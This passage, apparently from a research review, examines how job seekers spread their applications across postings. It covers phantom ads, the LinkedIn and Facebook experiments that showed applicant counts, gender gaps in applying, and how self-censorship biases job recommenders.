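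In the full model, candidates apply to new postings too often. Each hire may leave a phantom behind, and a phantom left by a two-day-old posting will mislead people for longer than one left by a three-week-old posting, but candidates have no reason to consider this. Albrecht and colleagues fitted the model to the American labour market of 2000–2008, assuming that employers leave up half of the ads for jobs that no longer exist. A planner who could tell candidates where to apply, and employers how many jobs to advertise and when to renew them, would raise total consumption by only a little under 1%. Almost all of that gain would come from lower costs for employers and very little from lower unemployment, because the extra hires would create more phantoms.

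Phantoms also explain the rush on Dice poorly, although Albrecht and colleagues count that rush as evidence for their theory. Dice sells employers a fixed number of slots, so an old ad takes up space that could go to a new one. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra found that the average posting came down after 9.4 days, while comparable jobs took about 40 days to fill. Most ads on Dice were therefore removed long before the job was filled.

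A rival theory, stock-flow matching, seems to fit Dice better. Under this theory, someone who has already looked through the older postings has only the new ones left to consider. Albrecht and colleagues object that this would give employers no reason to renew a listing, yet many do. The theory also implies that people who have been searching for a long time should apply only to new postings, but data from the job board SnagAJob show only a slight shift in that direction. Candidates who use several boards may avoid old ads on Dice simply out of habit from the other boards.

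### Jobs on Facebook in 2019

Jobs on Facebook, where the café advertised, is better for studying exposure because the data include each posting's views. Most people used the board on a phone, and between a fifth and a quarter were in the United States. Bhole and colleagues first described how applications and views were distributed, then turned to the experiments on showing applicant counts.

Fradkin and colleagues compared postings within commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, that had at least 100 postings. Even within one zone and week, some postings drew over 100 applications and others fewer than five. Their figures imply that a third of applications went to postings that already had more than 50 when the candidate first saw them, and about a fifth went to postings with fewer than five.

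Views were also uneven. When a zone's postings were ranked by views, the gap between the posting a quarter of the way from the top and the one a quarter of the way from the bottom was typically larger than the average number of views. For example, in a zone where the average posting had 200 views, these two might have had 260 and 40.

The linear correlation between a posting's views and its applications was 0.47, so differences in views account for about 22% of the variation in applications (0.47 squared is 0.22).

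The platform's true share of the blame could be higher or lower than 22%. Bhole and colleagues point out that a posting in a place with many job seekers gets more views without any help from the ranking. The ranking algorithm also learns from earlier users, so applications may have caused views. Other factors weaken the correlation even if exposure matters a great deal. A posting shown to a thousand people who can't do the job will have many views and few applications. The researchers also had no data on occupations, so their comparison within a zone may compare a cashier's job with one that requires a licence.

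### How much do pay, place and reputation explain?

Some jobs would attract many applications under any ranking. *LiJAR* (2017), LinkedIn's account of its own system, attributes some of the excess applications to the popularity of the company and the nature of the job. In an extreme case from *Job Recommender Systems*, office jobs at the United Nations in New York drew more than 1,500 applications per posting.

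Dice's data include job titles, skills and cities, so Davis and Samaniego de la Parra could test these explanations in more detail. Postings received a mean of 11 applications and a median of four. If candidates had applied at random, about 100 of the 5.4 million postings would have received no applications, but 1.1 million received none.

The average applicant, by contrast, was in a pool of 88. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra show that this figure always equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean:

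pool = M + σ²/M

If candidates applied at random, the variance would be about equal to the mean, and the pool would be only about 12. To see what accounts for the difference, they fitted a series of statistical models with a parameter, θ, that measures how far applications depart from chance. In these models the pool is M + 1 + θM, where M is the expected number of applications and θ is 0 when candidates apply at random. The table gives the pool for a posting with 10.5 expected applications, the average in the sample they used for these models.

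| What the model takes into account | θ | Average applicant's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.86 | 84 |
| Skill, city, month and time online | 1.59 | 28 |
| + type of employer and how people can apply | 1.28 | 25 |
| + stated pay | 1.27 | 25 |
| + job title | 1.14 | 23 |
| + individual employer | 0.98 | 22 |
| Random applications | 0 | 12 |

Skill and city, along with the month and time online, account for about three-quarters of the gap between the real pool of applications and the random one. Some cities have many more developers than others, and few developers will apply for an electrical engineer's job. Postings set to accept applications from third parties, such as staffing firms putting forward their own employees, also got more than three times as many applications as similar postings that did not.

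Stated pay makes almost no difference, but candidates may still consider pay. Only 17% of postings gave a figure, and candidates can roughly infer pay from a title such as "senior accountant". Davis and Samaniego de la Parra cite earlier work in which job titles explained more than 90% of the variation in advertised wages.

The number of openings can't explain much of the gap in the table, because these postings are for one opening each. It matters more for the quarter of Dice postings that stayed up longer than 30 days, most of which covered several openings. By subtraction, that quarter of postings received about half of all applications.

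Employers also limit how many applications popular postings get by taking them down early. When a posting's daily applications were two standard deviations above the norm for its skill, month and type of job, the employer took it down in about half the usual time.

Reputation is hard to study because well-regarded employers often offer better jobs. Ma, Sheng and Xie (2023), in *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market*, addressed this by matching postings on Dice to ratings from Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Glassdoor rounds each employer's average to one decimal place, so averages of 3.449 and 3.451 appear as 3.4 and 3.5. Employers whose rating had just rounded up got about 3% more views per posting and 7% more applications, and the effect was strongest for small and privately held firms. Applicants can reasonably use ratings to choose between employers, but here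 the jobs were practically the same. A 7% difference is much smaller than the gap between five applications and a hundred, but it came from only a tenth of a star in the displayed rating.

These findings don't show how much of the unevenness comes from the software. Adjusting for the employer also removes any effect of the ranking favouring famous companies. The remaining unevenness could come from the ranking, early luck, or something the researchers couldn't measure, such as a well-written description. To separate these causes, a platform has to change the ranking and see what candidates do. According to *Job Recommender Systems*, LinkedIn has done a version of this. When it moved less popular but still relevant postings to the top of the list, people applied for them.

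## Does seeing the number of applicants draw candidates in or put them off?

A platform can send people to an overlooked posting by changing the ranking, or it can leave the ranking alone and show candidates how many people have already applied. Showing this *applicant count* costs the platform almost nothing, but its effect depends on how candidates interpret it.

Suppose the café's posting shows 60 applicants and a similar café's shows three. A candidate may take the 60 as a sign that the first café is a good place to work. Economists call this *herding*, and if most candidates do it, showing the counts will make crowded postings even more crowded. Or the candidate may apply to the other café to avoid competing with 60 people. This is *competition avoidance*, and it would spread applications more evenly. The same person can have both reactions, so only an experiment can show which is stronger.

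### LinkedIn's count inside the posting

LinkedIn ran such an experiment for 16 days in March 2012. Gee (2017), in *The More You Know*, analysed the results for 2.3 million members in 235 countries and territories, who together viewed more than 100,000 postings from 23,000 companies. LinkedIn showed the number of applicants to a randomly chosen quarter of these members, about 580,000 people.

Members in the treatment group saw the count only after opening a posting's full description, where they might read that 162 people had clicked to apply. LinkedIn never displayed a count of zero. It counted finished applications when people applied through its own site, but could count only the people who clicked through when the employer took applications elsewhere.

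Gee's main analysis uses the first posting each member opened, because the applicant counts people have already seen may affect how they react to the next one.

| Share of people who | No count shown | Count shown | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started an application on the employer's site | 9.62% | 9.97% | 3.6% |
| Started an application on LinkedIn | 10.59% | 10.80% | 2.0% |
| Finished an application on LinkedIn | 2.54% | 2.63% | 3.5% |

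On employers' own sites, this works out to one extra application started for about every 290 people who opened a posting. The extra applications seem to have come from people who would otherwise not have applied for any job. Over the 16 days, the treatment group started slightly more applications per person (0.548 compared with 0.539), but among people who applied for at least one job, the two groups started about the same number each.

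High counts should have raised applications more than low ones if herding were the main reason, and less if competition avoidance were. Gee found no consistent pattern either way. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *The More You Know* (Gee, 2016), the effect on applications started at employers' sites shrank by 0.028 percentage points for every 100 extra applicants shown, with a margin of error three times that size.

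The flat average may hide opposite reactions to well-known and lesser-known employers. Gee classed companies as well known if they were on the *Forbes* list of the 2,000 biggest public companies. On employers' own sites, a count of 10 applicants raised the chance of starting an application to a lesser-known firm by about 0.5 percentage points but lowered it by about 0.2 points for a well-known one. A count of 100 raised the chance by 0.3 to 0.4 points for both. Gee suggests that candidates expect a company like Google to hire more people if more good candidates apply, so a high count there can signal a good job without seeming to ruin their chances. The pattern did not appear for applications made through LinkedIn, where few of the big companies' postings accepted applications.

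Gee also ran a small online survey in 2014, which showed people a job posting with a randomly chosen applicant count. Of the 74 explanations an assistant could classify, half were about avoiding competition, 27% about liking to have the information and 22% about popularity. People disagreed about which numbers were high. One woman said a count of two made her "very anxious", because she liked to think she was the only applicant.

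Gee favors the explanation that seeing any count reassures people, for instance that the posting is legitimate. This would explain why the number itself hardly mattered. If it is right, the effect should also be bigger for inexperienced job seekers and lesser-known firms. The estimates mostly point that way, but neither difference is statistically significant after a strict correction for the more than 150 hypotheses Gee tested.

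Gee understands that LinkedIn put applicant counts on all postings soon after the experiment and later let employers choose whether to show them. By June 2017, LinkedIn no longer seemed to offer that choice.

### Did the count help women more?

Gee expected the count to help women more because earlier research had found them more averse to uncertainty on average. The abstract of *The More You Know* published in *Management Science* reports that women's likelihood of finishing an application rose more than men's. The 2016 and 2017 versions also report this, along with two other results where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

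| Rise in the share of people who | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Started an application on the employer's site | 0.38 points | 0.35 points |
| Started an application on LinkedIn | 0.30 points | 0.13 points |
| Finished an application on LinkedIn | 0.21 points | 0.04 points |

Women finished an application for about 2.2% of the postings they opened, so a rise of 0.21 percentage points is an increase of roughly a tenth. That rise remains statistically significant after the strict correction, but the difference between the effects on women and men does not. Seeing the count probably led more women to finish applications, but the evidence that it helped them more than men is weak.

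*Telling job seekers how many other people have applied increases applications* (2018), a press release from Gee's university, Tufts, adds that seeing the number of applicants led more women to apply for "masculine" jobs. This result is probably an artefact of how Gee classified the jobs. A posting was classed as masculine if men made up more than 80% of its applicants in the control group. The average posting was the first one viewed by only about 16 people in that group, and about one in ten of them applied. A posting could therefore be classed as masculine because its only control-group applicant happened to be a man.

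By definition, few control-group women applied to the postings that Gee labelled masculine. The definition put no such limit on women in the treatment group, so they would seem more interested in those jobs even if the count had no effect. The size of the result is also evidence of this bias. For masculine postings on employers' sites, the count appeared to raise women's chance of starting an application by 11.7 percentage points, about 30 times its effect on women in general. Gee acknowledges that the definition lowers the control group's figure but argues that this doesn't affect the interpretation.

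According to the press release, Gee also speculated that a company looking for candidates of a particular gender could show the number of applicants only to those candidates. This would deliberately treat people unequally for a doubtful gain.

### Facebook's count in the list

Facebook ran three experiments on its job board between March and August 2019. It labelled job tiles with roughly how many people had applied, so candidates could see this before opening a posting. The label on postings with fewer than five applicants read "Be one of the first to apply". Other labels read 5–20, 21–50, 50–200 or 201+ applications. Facebook tried different colours and put the labels on every tile, every third tile or every tenth. Some versions labelled only the postings with fewer than five applicants. These details made little difference, so Bhole and colleagues pooled the versions. They had about 29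 million observations, each of one person in one experiment.

Total applications rose by 0.59%. The table groups applications by how many people had applied when the candidate first saw the posting, using figures from the online appendix by Fradkin and colleagues.

| Earlier applicants | Applications per 10,000 candidates, no label | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 650 | +23 |
| 5–20 | 890 | +3 |
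| 21–50 | 690 | −1 |
| 51–200 | 890 | −7 |
| 201 or more | 210 | −1 |

Only the rise for postings with fewer than five applicants and the fall for those with 51–200 are clearly different from zero. Bhole and colleagues report a rise of 3.8%, slightly more than the rounded figures in the table imply. Both changes are what we would expect if candidates avoid competition, and there is no sign that a high count drew more of them in.

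The labels made the distribution only slightly more even. The share of applications going to postings with fewer than five applicants rose from 19.5% to about 20.1%. Postings with up to 20 applicants gained 26 applications per 10,000 candidates, and busier postings lost nine. Only about a third of the gain could therefore have come from redirecting people away from busier postings, and the rest came from additional applications.

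Total applications rose even though people saw 4% fewer postings and opened 2% fewer. The label took up an extra line, so fewer tiles fitted on a phone screen. When Facebook labelled only every third tile, applications rose by about 2.5% for postings in those positions and fell by about 0.5% for the others, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. A label does not seem to take many applications away from the postings next to it.

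Bhole and colleagues found no detectable difference between men and women, and the effect was similar for jobs requiring low, medium and high levels of skill. But the effect varied a lot between experiments, from 0.9% to 6.4% for postings with few applicants. When Facebook repeated the same design, the effect was more than twice as large in July and August as it had been in June. Fradkin and colleagues could not explain the increase by changes in the users or in the number of applications per posting. A platform that adds such labels therefore can't count on a particular result.

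An employer with an overlooked posting might worry that the label would attract people who don't really want the job. In the third experiment, Bhole and colleagues compared applications from candidates who saw labels with those from candidates who didn't. The labelled group's applications were about 2% nearer the front of the queue and went to postings that ended up with about 2% fewer applications in total. Employers opened a slightly larger share of them, by about 0.1 percentage points. They contacted both groups at the same rate, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.5% in the labelled group's rate.

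### What one more rival costs

Bhole and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. The value of applying for a job is

u = v − k·a − c

Here *v* is what an application would be worth if nobody else applied, *a* is the number of other applications, and *k* is how much each one lowers that value. *c* is the trouble of applying, minus any extra value from the job being a particularly good fit for this candidate. The candidate applies if *u* is above zero.

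The café has a high *k* because it has only one position, while Amazon's driver jobs have a low one. Suppose *v* is 10 and *c* is 5 for both jobs, and each has 12 applications. If *k* is 0.5 for the café, the value of applying is 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, and the candidate doesn't apply. If *k* is 0.02 for Amazon, the value is 4.76, and the candidate applies. Telling people the count therefore matters much more for the café. A herder would have a negative *k*, so each extra applicant would make the job more attractive.

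Without a count, candidates have to guess *a*. In the model, exposure is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average posting has an exposure of 0.5. But candidates see highly exposed postings more often, so the average exposure of the postings they see is two-thirds. A sensible candidate therefore expects as many applicants as a posting with an exposure of two-thirds would get. If the platform reveals the true exposure, applications rise for every posting below that level and fall for every posting above it. For the same reason, the average applicant on the ten-posting job board was in a much larger pool than the average posting had.

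Showing the number of applicants can increase total applications if candidates overestimate how many other people use the site. On a new and growing platform, they may well not know how many do.

The 2026 version adds herding to the model. Early candidates get a hint about whether a job is good, and later candidates know this but get no hint themselves. To them, few applications could mean good odds or a job that better-informed people turned down. If this herding effect is strong enough, applications can jump once the count is higher than a bad job could have attracted. If only competition matters, the effect of seeing the count should be largest at the lowest counts and decline from there. The Facebook results look more like this, although they could also include a weak herding effect.

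### Separating the two motives

An experiment on a live site changes people's beliefs about both the competition and the job. To separate these effects, Fradkin and colleagues surveyed 1,189 people. They recruited them on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe their experiments in advance. Each person chose three times between jobs at two fictional companies, Blank Co and Brown Co. Brown Co always paid $2 an hour more, for example $20 instead of $18, and the researchers randomly chose which company had fewer applicants.

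About half of the people also saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI system, of their chance of getting an offer. This was meant to hold the odds constant, so that people wouldn't need the number of applicants to judge them. Anyone who still cared about the number would need another reason. If they thought popular jobs were better, they should prefer the job with *more* applicants.

The researchers scored each answer as 1 for the better-paid job, −1 for the other and 0 for no preference. These are the averages:

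| | Better-paid job has more applicants | Better-paid job has fewer applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No odds shown | −0.02 | 0.85 |
| Odds shown | 0.38 | 0.88 |

When people weren't shown their odds, they split evenly between the two jobs if the better-paid one had more applicants, so the larger number of applicants offset the extra $2 an hour. Showing the odds reduced the effect of the count from 0.87 to 0.50, so much of people's dislike of crowded jobs is about their chances. The remaining effect still put people off the crowded job, whereas herding predicts that they would be drawn to it. People may not have fully trusted the AI's estimate, or they may dislike competing even when the odds are the same.

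Men and women did not differ significantly in the survey either. People who had looked for a job in the past year avoided crowds more strongly than those who had not. The survey asked about hypothetical choices between two unfamiliar companies, and Gee's results for well-known firms suggest that a famous name can change how people interpret the number of applicants.

### Why LinkedIn and Facebook got different results

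Bhole and colleagues think the main reason is when candidates learn the count. On Facebook, people could compare labels as they scrolled and decide which postings to open. On LinkedIn, they saw the count only after choosing a posting, when they were deciding whether to apply for that one job. Someone put off by 200 applicants had no posting with fewer applicants in view.

The results are closer among people who had already opened a posting. Gee found that showing the count raised the share who finished an application by 3.5%. On Facebook, applications per opened posting rose by between less than 1% and more than 6%, depending on the label. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Facebook labels also changed which postings people opened.

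The range of counts may matter too. Facebook's effect was almost entirely for postings with fewer than five applicants, while three-quarters of the postings that LinkedIn members opened first had nine or more. Gee's analysis split the counts into five equal groups, so any special effect of a very low count would have been diluted. Facebook also worded these low counts as an invitation to apply, whereas LinkedIn just gave a number. LinkedIn's users were also more highly educated, and 42% were in the United States, roughly twice Facebook's share.

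### What if everyone saw the counts?

Both experiments compared people who saw applicant counts with people who didn't, but the two groups competed for the same jobs. Facebook included at most half of its job seekers in each experiment. An extra application from someone who saw a label could reduce the chances of someone who didn't, and the comparison would not measure this harm.

Counts would also be a worse guide if everyone acted on them at once. Suppose the quiet café has three applicants. If only one candidate sees the label and applies, that person has three rivals. If everyone sees it and twenty people apply that afternoon, each has 22 rivals. None of them could have known this from the count, which includes only people who have already applied.

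Showing everyone the number of applicants could still be worthwhile if it brought applicants to jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. In the model, it helps people who would have applied to the crowded postings anyway, because they face fewer rivals, and hurts those who would have applied to the quiet postings anyway, because they face more. The overall effect on candidates could be positive or negative. Neither experiment has good enough hiring data to settle this, since Gee could match fewer than 3,000 people to a job at a company where they had applied, and Facebook's records of what happened after an application are incomplete.

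Bhole and colleagues suggest an experiment across whole commuting zones, showing counts to everyone in some zones and to nobody in others. The people who lose out to redirected candidates would then mostly be in the same group as those candidates, so the researchers could measure the net effect. The counts would still be incomplete, because candidates and employers use several sites at once, and the café with three applicants on Facebook might have fifty on Indeed.

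## Who holds back from applying, and why?

A candidate can see a suitable posting with few applicants and still not apply. *Self-censorship* is a suitable candidate's decision not to apply, for reasons such as low confidence, expected rejection or dislike of competition. It is hard to study because nobody records decisions not to apply, and these decisions are often sensible, such as when the candidate couldn't do the job.

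### Do women apply only when they meet every requirement?

The popular claim that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements, while women wait until they meet 100%, has no data behind it, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. Sheryl Sandberg's 2013 bestseller *Lean In* made the claim famous. In *Why Women Don't Apply for Jobs Unless They're 100% Qualified*, Mohr (2014) attributed it to an internal report at Hewlett-Packard and doubted the usual conclusion that women need more confidence. The Behavioural Insights Team says journalists later found that the claim rested on a speculative comment by a senior executive.

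Researchers at the same company tested the claim in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022). They showed 10,468 people an advert for an invented job that required skills such as leadership and teamwork. Participants said how likely they were to apply, then completed a checklist of 70 specific work experiences, which measured their qualifications without relying on their confidence. Men and women scored about the same. Among people who were likely to apply, the men had 52.1% of the experiences on average and the women 55.7%. These are averages rather than cutoffs, but the 3.6-point gap is far smaller than the claimed gap between 60% and 100%.

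The gap also came entirely from the less qualified half of the sample; in the more qualified half, women were as willing to apply as men. So the result could mean that underqualified men overrate themselves, rather than that suitable women hold back. Nicks and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, though they lean towards male overconfidence.

Four German studies in Salwender and Stahlberg (2024), *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified*, reached a similar conclusion. The first asked 289 students to imagine that a CV was their own. Women and men were equally willing to apply, whether the CV met 60% or 100% of the requirements. In the other three, people judged a job against their own qualifications, and the gender difference was small and inconsistent. Women did consistently say that they wanted to be better prepared before applying, but this did not reliably lead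 to different decisions about a particular job.

All of these decisions were hypothetical. LinkedIn's 2019 data on real behaviour, which Nicks and colleagues summarise, show that women viewed about as many postings as men but applied to fewer, especially when the job was more senior than their own. The women who applied were more likely to get hired than the men who did. This suggests women are choosier, but a lack of confidence need not be the cause. Nicks and colleagues point out that women do more unpaid care work, which leaves less time for applications and makes a long commute harder.

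### Not knowing where the bar is

Better evidence that qualified women hold back comes from Upwork, a freelancing site. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024), in *Whether to Apply*, studied jobs in fields that people associate with men, and varied how adverts described the required qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want* reports that 6% of qualified women and 22% of qualified men applied for the top "expert" role when the advert asked in general terms for expertise in management or analytical thinking, and that 29% of qualified women applied when it stated the required test scores.

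The vague advert left candidates to guess both their own ability and the employer's standard. Coffman and Collis (2020) report in the experiment's registration, *When to Apply?*, that women were less likely to think themselves well qualified, because they forecast lower ability for themselves and thought the employer's standard was higher. Stating the required score removes the doubt about the standard. It had mixed effects on men.

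Nicks and colleagues also tried replacing "good leadership skills" in one version of their advert with a more specific sentence about having managed at least two people, or having led others towards a goal. Readers didn't find it any clearer, and if anything the gap between men and women grew. Unlike a test score, the longer text still didn't specify how much was enough. Women rated themselves higher than men did when they judged each requirement separately, but lower when they judged the job as a whole. This suggests that a platform could ask candidates to check each requirement before they decide whether to apply, though nobody has shown that this works.

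### Competition and expected bias

Experiments also find that some people avoid competitive jobs even when they could do them. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2015) found that adverts that made a job sound more competitive, more masculine or less certain in its pay put off women more than men. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Stereotypes and the Gender Application Gap*, Scholz (2026) found that women were less willing than men to pay for a chance at highly paid positions, with no such gap for lower-paid ones. But facing many rival applicants differs from working under a competitive pay scheme, and men and women reacted alike in the Facebook experiments with applicant counts.

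Candidates may also not apply because they expect the employer to be biased. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an online experiment with 2,488 American candidates. The candidates took a ten-question coding test, then chose repeatedly between applying for a job, which paid $1 if a recruiter picked them, and a guaranteed payment that rose from 5 cents to $1.25. Turning down larger guaranteed payments indicated a greater willingness to apply. Recruiters saw a short CV with the candidate's education, favourite subject and results on two of the test questions. One version of the CV also showed gender and age, and the "blind" version hid them.

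When recruiters could see gender, women were 0.21 standard deviations less willing to apply than men with similar CVs. Hiding gender shrank the gap by about a quarter, because women became more willing to apply and men didn't change. Women's caution was justified, since recruiters who could see gender were less willing to hire them than men with the same CV. Self-doubt probably explains much of the remaining gap. Women's guesses of their own scores were about half a point lower than those of men who had done equally well.

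Each candidate chose under both conditions in turn, which may have drawn attention to the information missing from the blind CV. When Boring and colleagues used only each person's first choice, they could no longer detect an effect of blinding, but that comparison was too imprecise to rule one out. Expected bias therefore looks like a real but modest part of the gap.

Blind applications also had a drawback. The researchers told every candidate, truthfully, that one recruiter had turned them down. Women and older candidates lost more interest in applying again when that recruiter hadn't seen their gender and age. A blind rejection is harder to blame on bias, so the most likely explanation is the candidate's test score.

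Men considering a mostly female occupation may respond to different things. Delfino varied the recruitment messages in the UK's national programme for social workers. Changing men's impression of how many male colleagues they would have did not affect their applications. Telling them that past recruits had not been very effective in the job attracted more and better male applicants. Survey answers suggest that this message changed how much talented men expected to stand out.

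### Pessimists and optimists in France

People can also misjudge their overall chances of finding work. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, worked with the French public employment service to study whether advice should depend on whether job seekers are too optimistic or too pessimistic. In October 2023, 52,465 job seekers estimated their chance of finding a job within three months. The researchers predicted the likely error in each estimate using a model trained on earlier surveys, for which they already knew who had found work. The model classed 17,073 people as pessimists and the other 35,392 as optimists.

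These are the averages for people who got no advice:

| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a job within three months | 15.8% | 59.0% |
| Share who found one | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| Hours spent searching per week | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Lowest monthly pay they would accept | €2,055 | €2,091 |
| Applications sent | 1.39 | 1.22 |

The pessimists underestimated their chances by only three points, while the optimists overestimated theirs by 28. Pessimists also sent slightly more applications, but they searched for fewer hours and aimed for lower pay, which may be a form of holding back.

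The researchers randomly chose four-fifths of each group to receive advice. Optimists got the standard advice, a list of four occupations close to the one they wanted. Pessimists got either that list or a motivational message, which said that searching works and that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week on it. If the lowest pay they would accept was below the typical minimum for their occupation and region, the message also encouraged them to apply for jobs that paid that typical minimum.

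Among optimists who already used the service's website to apply, the list raised applications to advertised jobs by 11% and those to the suggested occupations by 21%. The increase came from people who already thought they had a decent chance outside their main occupation. The list did not get more optimists into work within a year.

The pessimists largely ignored the suggested occupations, but the list nearly doubled the number of times they approached firms directly. It also raised the share in work within a year by 1.8 percentage points, from 40.7%, though this gain was at the edge of statistical significance. The motivational message raised that share by 2.2 points, added 0.9 hours of searching a week and raised the pay people would accept by 1.9%. Pessimists who got the message sent no more applications than before, but those who had been aiming low applied for better-paid jobs.

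Crépon and colleagues conclude that advice works best when it addresses what is holding a person back. The results on hours and pay fit this, but they come from a follow-up survey that fewer than a quarter of participants answered. The employment results don't show that tailored advice gets more pessimists into work, because 2.2 and 1.8 points are too close to tell apart. There is some sign that the message led to better-paid jobs for people with low pay expectations, but that comparison covers only those who found work.

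Neither kind of advice noticeably changed what people believed about their chances. Crépon and colleagues think the list drew attention to options people already thought were good, and the message gave them a standard to live up to. If so, correcting mistaken beliefs may matter less than getting people to act on the beliefs they have.

### The effort of starting

In *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues (2024) tested this last step more directly through an experiment in Lahore, Pakistan. They studied Job Talash ("job search" in Urdu), a free service that they helped to run for 9,831 candidates. They found the candidates through a citywide household survey, which reached many people whom job-search studies usually miss. Almost a third neither had a job nor were looking for one.

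About once a month, Job Talash compared new postings with each candidate's education, experience and preferred occupations, and texted the candidate any that matched. The text gave the job title, firm, location and pay. The service had no website where candidates could browse jobs. To apply, the candidate had to phone before a deadline, usually about ten days away, and the service then sent the firm a standard CV. The call cost less than 1% of a day's pay at the minimum wage.

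A random half of the candidates also received a call. Staff read out the information that was already in the text and asked whether the person would like to apply. They had instructions not to encourage anyone, and supervisors checked recordings. Over four years the service made 1.1 million matches, each one a pairing of a candidate with a suitable posting. For every 10,000 matches, the results were:

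| | Text only | Added by the call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 19 | 132 |
| Interviews | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Interviews per 100 applications | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Applications rose from 0.2% of matches to 1.5%, and the added ones led to interviews almost as often as the others. This is surprising, because extra applications should do worse if people apply first where their chances are best. Of the added applications, 5.9% led to interviews, with a margin of error from 4.9% to 6.9%, so any decline was small. The added applications also went to jobs that were about as attractive as the others in pay, hours and commuting distance.

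Vyborny and colleagues explain this with a model in which the effort needed to start applying varies. In a month when candidates are ill or busy with family, they apply for nothing and miss good jobs along with bad ones. A call leads them to apply for those good jobs. It also leads people who would have applied anyway to apply for some weaker jobs as well, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

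Several smaller experiments narrowed down why the call worked. Reminding candidates by text that they could ask for a free callback had about a hundredth of the call's effect, so the cost of phoning was not the obstacle. Letting them choose a time for the callback had a quarter of the effect. A second text listing the same jobs had one-fourteenth of the effect, so most people hadn't simply forgotten. Pressure doesn't seem to explain the result either, because people who answered the early calls were more likely to answer later ones, and they did not just pick the first job on the list to get off the phone. The remaining explanations are the mental effort of dealing with a text, fear of rejection, and putting things off until the deadline passes. Vyborny and colleagues could not separate these.

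Jobs also got extra applications when the service randomly placed them at the top of the list, but only 2.4% of those applications led to interviews. Making it easier to start an application produced extra applications that were much more likely to lead to interviews.

The call worked for women and men, for people with and without jobs, and at all levels of education. But only about 5% of the adults in the survey had signed up, so the findings apply to people willing to join such a service. It is also unclear whether the interviews led to jobs. A later survey found employment one percentage point higher among people who received calls, with a margin of error of about four points.

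The extra applicants might also have taken interviews from others. The researchers checked for this *spillover* by comparing postings that happened to match more candidates on the call list with those that matched fewer. The call's benefit was no smaller where more rivals had received one. However, firms got about 70% of their applicants from elsewhere, so the calls changed only a small part of the competition. On a dominant platform where everyone got a call, the extra applications could cause congestion.

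### How holding back gets into the data

A platform's records usually look the same whether a candidate disliked a job, doubted they would get it or never got round to applying. The LinkedIn recommender that counts anything short of an application as a negative example treats all three alike. What such a system estimates is a product:

P(applies) = P(wants the job) × P(applies if they want it)

Suppose that 30% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men want the expert job on Upwork. With 6% of the women and 22% of the men applying, a fifth of the women who want the job would apply, compared with almost three-quarters of the men. The recommender has data on who applies but not on who wants the job, so it learns that women are about a quarter as interested as men. It could learn this even without data on gender, if past job titles or working hours differ between women and men.

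Suppose a more basic job draws applications from 10% of each group. The recommender ranks the expert job above it for men and below it for women. If it can show only one of the two jobs, qualified women stop seeing the expert job, so they can't send the applications that would correct the recommender's estimate. If the employer had stated the required test score, 29% of the women would have applied, and the recommender would have ranked the expert job first for them too.

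The Lahore results suggest how many interested candidates a platform might overlook. Only 21% of candidates who got texts alone ever applied for anything, compared with 44% of those who also got calls. A recommender trained on the text-only group would have no evidence of interest from the other 79%. Assuming the calls discouraged nobody, about three in ten of these candidates would have applied for something if they had also been called.

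Training on hires doesn't avoid the problem, because people get hired only for jobs they apply for. Training on the success rate of applications can cause the opposite error. If women apply only when they are very well qualified, their applications succeed more often, as LinkedIn found. A recommender with incomplete data on qualifications could then overestimate the chances of women who have not applied. The gap between women and men would be smaller in data on views, since both viewed similar numbers of postings on LinkedIn, but a view is weaker evidence that someone wants the job.

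The same problem can affect software that screens applicants for employers. Koren (2023), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, points out that such software often assumes its data come from a fixed population, when candidates choose whether to apply. In Koren's mathematical model, two candidates compete for one position and the screener judges one of them less accurately. That candidate is more hesitant to apply, so over time the screener has less data to learn from and the gap in accuracy widens. Koren offers no field data on the size of the effect.

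In the French experiment, any reluctance to apply would affect the recommender's suggestions, because two of the four occupations on each list were the ones to which people with the same target job most often applied. If nurses rarely dare to apply for management jobs, the software won't suggest management to other nurses. Crépon and colleagues compared these suggestions with hiring records for the 150 most common target occupations. In more than two-thirds of cases, the alternative occupation that most often hired such people was among the top two by applications. This is somewhat reassuring, but an occupation that suitable people never apply for would be missing from the hiring records too.

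## What changes when candidates hear of a job sooner?

In Lahore, phone calls got people to apply for jobs they had already received a text about. LinkedIn tried telling people sooner, by alerting them within minutes of an employer publishing a suitable job. An early alert can help a candidate find a job they would otherwise have missed. It can also put their application near the front of the queue, ahead of other people's. Whether early alerts make things fairer depends on who gets them and how much of the benefit is taken from other applicants.

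### What is an early application worth?

The best evidence is from Jobs on Facebook, where interview rates were more than 65% lower for later applications to the same posting. Bhole and colleagues found that the posting's age also mattered, though less. Among applications with the same place in the queue, those that arrived when the posting was older did worse.

A rough estimate from the study's figures is that each time an application's place in the queue doubled, say from 10th to 20th, the chance that the employer opened it was about 4.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 57%. This estimate compares applications across different postings, so part of the drop may arise only because employers with hundreds of applicants open a smaller share of them.

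Fradkin and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require early applicants to be better. In their model, an employer may hire before everyone has applied. Suppose ten people apply for the café's job in the first few days and ten more apply later. The café picks at random, and there is an even chance that it does so before the second ten arrive. The chances of getting the job are

early applicant: ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/20 = 7.5%

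late applicant: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/20 = 2.5%

Applying early triples a person's chances, but the café hires one person either way.

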